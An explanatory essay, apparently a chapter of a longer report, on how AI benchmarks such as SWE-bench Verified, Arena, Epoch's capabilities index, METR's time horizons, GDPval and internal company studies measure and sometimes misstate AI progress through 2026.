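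OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for scoring before the revision, along with their solutions. This access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a test of about 43 problems, which means it missed roughly one. It must have solved nearly all the withheld problems too, so OpenAI's access can't explain its score either.

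### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a system's training data. It is hard to avoid when a test uses public material and developers train models on much of the internet. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each a fault that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 public Python projects. A model receives the report and the faulty code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests, which the projects' programmers wrote alongside their own fix.

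OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had screened 1,699 problems from an earlier version of the benchmark. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

To look for faulty tests, engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests rejected correct fixes. One required a new function with the name "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for repairs that nobody had asked for. If a model can solve everything except these 82 problems, its score is

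$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} \approx 84\%$$

The best reported score was already 80.9%, so little of the remaining improvement depended on programming skill. A model could score higher if it had seen the original fixes, much as a network can get the highest scores on ImageNet's official labels only by repeating their errors.

OpenAI noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not mention, but the model's written reasoning included information about the setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given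 only the problem's identification number.

This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the answers. It does not show how many points they gained, because a model that had memorized a fix might have produced it anyway. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in which tests its competitors use. But the faulty tests are reason enough to distrust small differences in score, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark as "Flawed".

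The secret test labels gave ImageNet's contest better protection, though not against every kind of gaming, as Baidu's extra submissions had shown.

### Selective reporting on Arena

Arena is a public website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. Under the usual chess formula, a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53% of the votes against the lower-rated model.

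In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues argued that Arena's rules favoured large companies, because a company could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They found that Meta had tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points, the highest-rated version will score about two standard errors, or 10 points, above its true level. This is nearly half the gap between the four companies in 2026.

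Picking the best of several versions is normal development if they really differ and the company releases the one it picked. The ranking is misleading if that version led by luck, or if the company releases a different one. Stanford HAI also cites the study's finding that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on tests drawn from Arena, so a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site's users. Critics accused Meta of using special versions to improve its Llama 4 rankings and of training on benchmark questions. Meta disputed these claims.

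### Combining many benchmarks into one scale

A saturated test cannot rank the newest models, and a very hard one cannot rank old ones. Combined indices try to get around this by linking tests through the models that took more than one of them. The method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

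$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big) \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is high if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes models from failing most of them to solving most of them.

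Ho and colleagues fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but each model had scores on at least four benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index uses different units. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on that index.

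On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The table compares their predicted scores on WinoGrande and on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 83% | 93% | 10 points |
| Invented benchmark | 3% | 65% | 62 points |

The same improvement in the model looks modest on one test and spectacular on the other. New Atlas, a technology news site, pointed to the "close-to-vertical" lines for the newest tests in the 2024 AI Index chart. A steep line can mean that progress has sped up, or that the test covers a narrow range of difficulty and models happened to be passing through it. A 30-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam is ambiguous in the same way.

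A combined scale can help separate these explanations. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on average, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rate seemed to almost double in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tried their method on simulated data with no change in speed, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so the result needs support from other evidence.

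A faulty or contaminated benchmark still affects the index, because the method does not correct its scores. The index also depends on which benchmarks are included, and Ho and colleagues think theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding information. The difficulty estimates for the newest tests are uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet.

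A single number also doesn't show what each model is good at. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some Gemini models did the opposite. Someone choosing a model to write software would learn more from a good programming test than from the index.

Other indices rank models similarly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares Epoch AI's index with one built from a different set of benchmarks and finds a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. *Messier* (2026) fits a simpler statistical model of the same kind to a separate set of records of AI agents' attempts at tasks, and its ranking also agrees with Epoch AI's. This agreement makes it unlikely that the ranking depends on a few unusual tests. However, it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a high correlation is easy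 to get when the models range from weak to very strong, and because different benchmarks can share faults such as contamination.

Ho and colleagues' scale has no human baseline. To add one, researchers would need to give the same people many of the same tests. The existing individual human scores come from validators on one test, the best expert on another and Karpathy on ImageNet, so combining them would not measure any one person's ability.

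## Tests on real work

One popular measure of AI progress is expressed in human working time. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. Because a horizon of eight hours sounds like a day's work, people readily treat the measure as a forecast about jobs. It can now be compared with studies of real work, which cover programmers, freelance projects and AI companies' own research.

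### METR's time horizon

To measure the human times, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the model's horizon, the curve is

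$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.7 should complete about 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 30 minutes.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model takes. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and a model's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. It always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes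 solved the rest.

METR first reported in March 2025 that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228, which changed many of the estimates:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
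| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 min |

The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the estimates for older models moved down and those for newer models moved up, even though the models had not changed.

The intervals are widest for the best models because the test has few tasks that are hard enough for them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at its release in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable.

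*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's next update, was published on November 20 and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the horizon is already at the top of that range.

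Two recent reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats each human time as exactly known and ignores people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for both problems and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the longest tasks would then look shorter than they are. The public data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

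The other reanalysis concerns the scale. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The models between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed through this easier range. A steady doubling time can hide a change in the speed of progress, much as percentage points did on ImageNet.

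The more common mistake is to read the horizon as a statement about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, but METR disagrees with that reading. Its tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic check, and its human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who already knows it. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

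### The developer trial

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, which let it compare its own measure with ordinary programming. According to the summary quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects, whose code is public, that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

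These developers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The tasks took them around two hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so one might have expected it to save a good deal of time.

The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before the trial, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they believed they took 80 minutes with it, but the average was 119. Dubach (2026) calls this a perception gap of 39 points.

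The trial was small, and its setting was unfavourable to AI. The developers knew their code well, which left less for an assistant to add, and their high standards for changes made its work more likely to fall short. One of them later wrote that he had kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the trial left out some of the tasks on which AI helped most. It is still good evidence that a model can do well on self-contained programming tasks without speeding up experts in their own projects.

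METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results point towards a speed-up, but both intervals in the follow-up include zero. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to social media posts that announced an 18% productivity gain. The larger problem is selection bias, which may also have affected the first trial. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an "unreliable signal", mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some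 tasks to avoid doing them without AI. The pay was also lower than before, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

These refusals probably make the measured benefit too small, because the people and tasks that depend most on AI are missing. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of this in the published data. It estimated that AI sped up the work by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large saving, and by 25% for the developer who gained most. The developers could therefore tell to some extent where AI would help. This supports the view that the withheld tasks mattered, but it doesn't show how much AI would have sped them up.

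So nobody has a good experimental estimate of how much the tools of late 2026 help experienced developers. The 2025 slowdown is too old to provide one, but it is still a strong reason to distrust people's own estimates. METR (2026) used it that way in a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, arguing that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

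### Paid work in other professions

Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 test models on work that people are paid to do. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI asked professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

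For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 completed freelance projects, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version in place of the freelancer's. The best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

Two tests of paid work gave 47.6% and 2.5% within about a month of each other. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average, compared with seven for the GDPval tasks, and many required several kinds of file that had to fit together. The GDPval tasks came with the necessary documents and asked for one finished product, without allowing questions to a client or a second draft. The scoring also differs. GDPval's headline figure doesn't distinguish a result slightly worse than the expert's from an unusable one, so a model that ties with an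 expert half the time may produce unusable work the other half.

The 2.5% result predates all of the 2026 models, so it is a poor guide to what AI can do now. It does show that "paid work" is as broad a label as "image recognition", and that a score on one sample of paid work may be close to useless for predicting the score on another.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies have the best models and strong reasons to use them, so their own research is a good place to look for practical gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) examined the tasks that the company's researchers give to AI agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

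Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task. They succeeded at 79% of the work in monitoring training runs but only 25% in writing inference code, which serves a finished model to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day.

A 46% success rate can save a lot of time or none, depending on how hard it is to tell a success from a failure. Suppose a task takes a researcher $T$ minutes. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes $c$ minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails, the researcher has to do the whole task. The expected time is

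$$c + (1-p)\,T$$

which is less than $T$ only if $c < pT$. For a three-hour task, the limits are:

| Success rate | Time saved only if instructing and checking take less than |
|---|---|
| 79% | 142 minutes |
| 46% | 83 minutes |
| 25% | 45 minutes |

This calculation leaves out the value of a half-finished attempt, which would make the agent look more useful, and the harm from failures that nobody catches, which would make it look less useful. By the same reasoning, the developers in METR's trial could have lost time reading AI suggestions that they then rejected. They accepted fewer than 44% of the suggestions they got.

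OpenAI's 46% also looks low beside METR's chart. If GPT-6 Astra completes half of all week-long tasks, it ought to complete nearly all three-hour ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this comparison at the stricter level of 80% success. Naam calculates that METR's chart implies an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which is therefore about 12 minutes. When Naam used the scores of the models that OpenAI's staff actually had, the ratio fell to 33.

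The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a combined benchmark index, not a METR measurement. The two sets of human times probably differ too, because a researcher at OpenAI would finish a familiar job faster than one of METR's contractors. An 80% success rate is also very demanding for unscreened tasks. If 15% of the tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a missing file, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%. If more than 20% are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon. These points could explain much of the 33-fold gap, though I would be surprised if they explained all of it. OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

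METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how fast a company's research is moving as a whole. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration came from AI. They calculate that this means a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

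This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because agents that fail at half of their longer tasks can still speed up research if they are cheap to run and their failures are easy to spot. But the outcome in METR's estimate depends on benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public version of the argument centres on a capability index, which is built from test scores. The argument therefore shows that scores are rising faster, and inferring faster progress in general requires the same premises as any other benchmark claim.

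METR had other evidence, including data on training and interviews with staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how far it supports the estimate. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

### Mathematics

In the months when models were saturating FrontierMath's hardest tier, AI systems also began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics, producing results that specialists had wanted for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

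Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so AI did not mostly disprove conjectures, even though a computer can search for counterexamples by brute force. Ranking problems by mentions favours famous ones over useful ones, so the count is a better measure of how much AI can prove than of how much the proofs matter.

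The local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, is one example. OpenAI's models found a proof on October 18, 2026. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. A day after the models found the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

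Contamination cannot explain a result like this, because no answer existed for a model to memorise, and no human baseline is needed to see that it is an advance. It is less clear that the test scores predicted it. FrontierMath problems have answers that their makers already know, while solving an open problem requires a proof that nobody has. A best score of 38% in the spring hardly implied that a third of the most-discussed open problems would be solved by December. The scores indicated the right direction but, if anything, understated the progress that followed.

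### Why some scores carried over

The usual explanation for the difference between mathematics and other work is that a computer can check mathematical answers. In one version of this explanation, checking makes training easier. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success, so there must be a quick and reliable way to recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven the gains in programming and mathematics but is harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction. In the other version, checking makes unreliable systems more useful. A wrong proof does little harm if Lean rejects it in minutes, so a system that fails nine times out of ten can still be valuable.

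METR's November update contains some evidence for a link with checking. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the weakness may not last. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, said he was not surprised by the shortfall and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

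Checkable answers seem to help, but they are not enough. Programmers can run and time inference code, which makes it easier to check than most work, yet OpenAI's agents managed only 25% of it. Specialists could check the answers from the retinopathy system in Thailand, but dim rooms and slow connections still caused problems.

A second difference is how much of the task the question states. A mathematical conjecture is complete as written, and so is an ImageNet photograph with its list of classes. But developers on an open-source project follow unwritten habits built up over years, which a model doesn't know, and freelance clients have preferences that emerge only when they see a draft. This would explain why developers gained so little from a model with a one-hour horizon, and why the models METR tested did worse on messy tasks.

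Both explanations are conjectures. AI's success in mathematics can't be used to separate them, because mathematics has both checkable answers and questions that include all the necessary information. The leading AI companies have also put a great deal of effort into it. Researchers could separate the causes by giving agents the same jobs with and without an experienced employee's background knowledge, and with and without an automatic check, then measuring how long it takes people to get an acceptable result.
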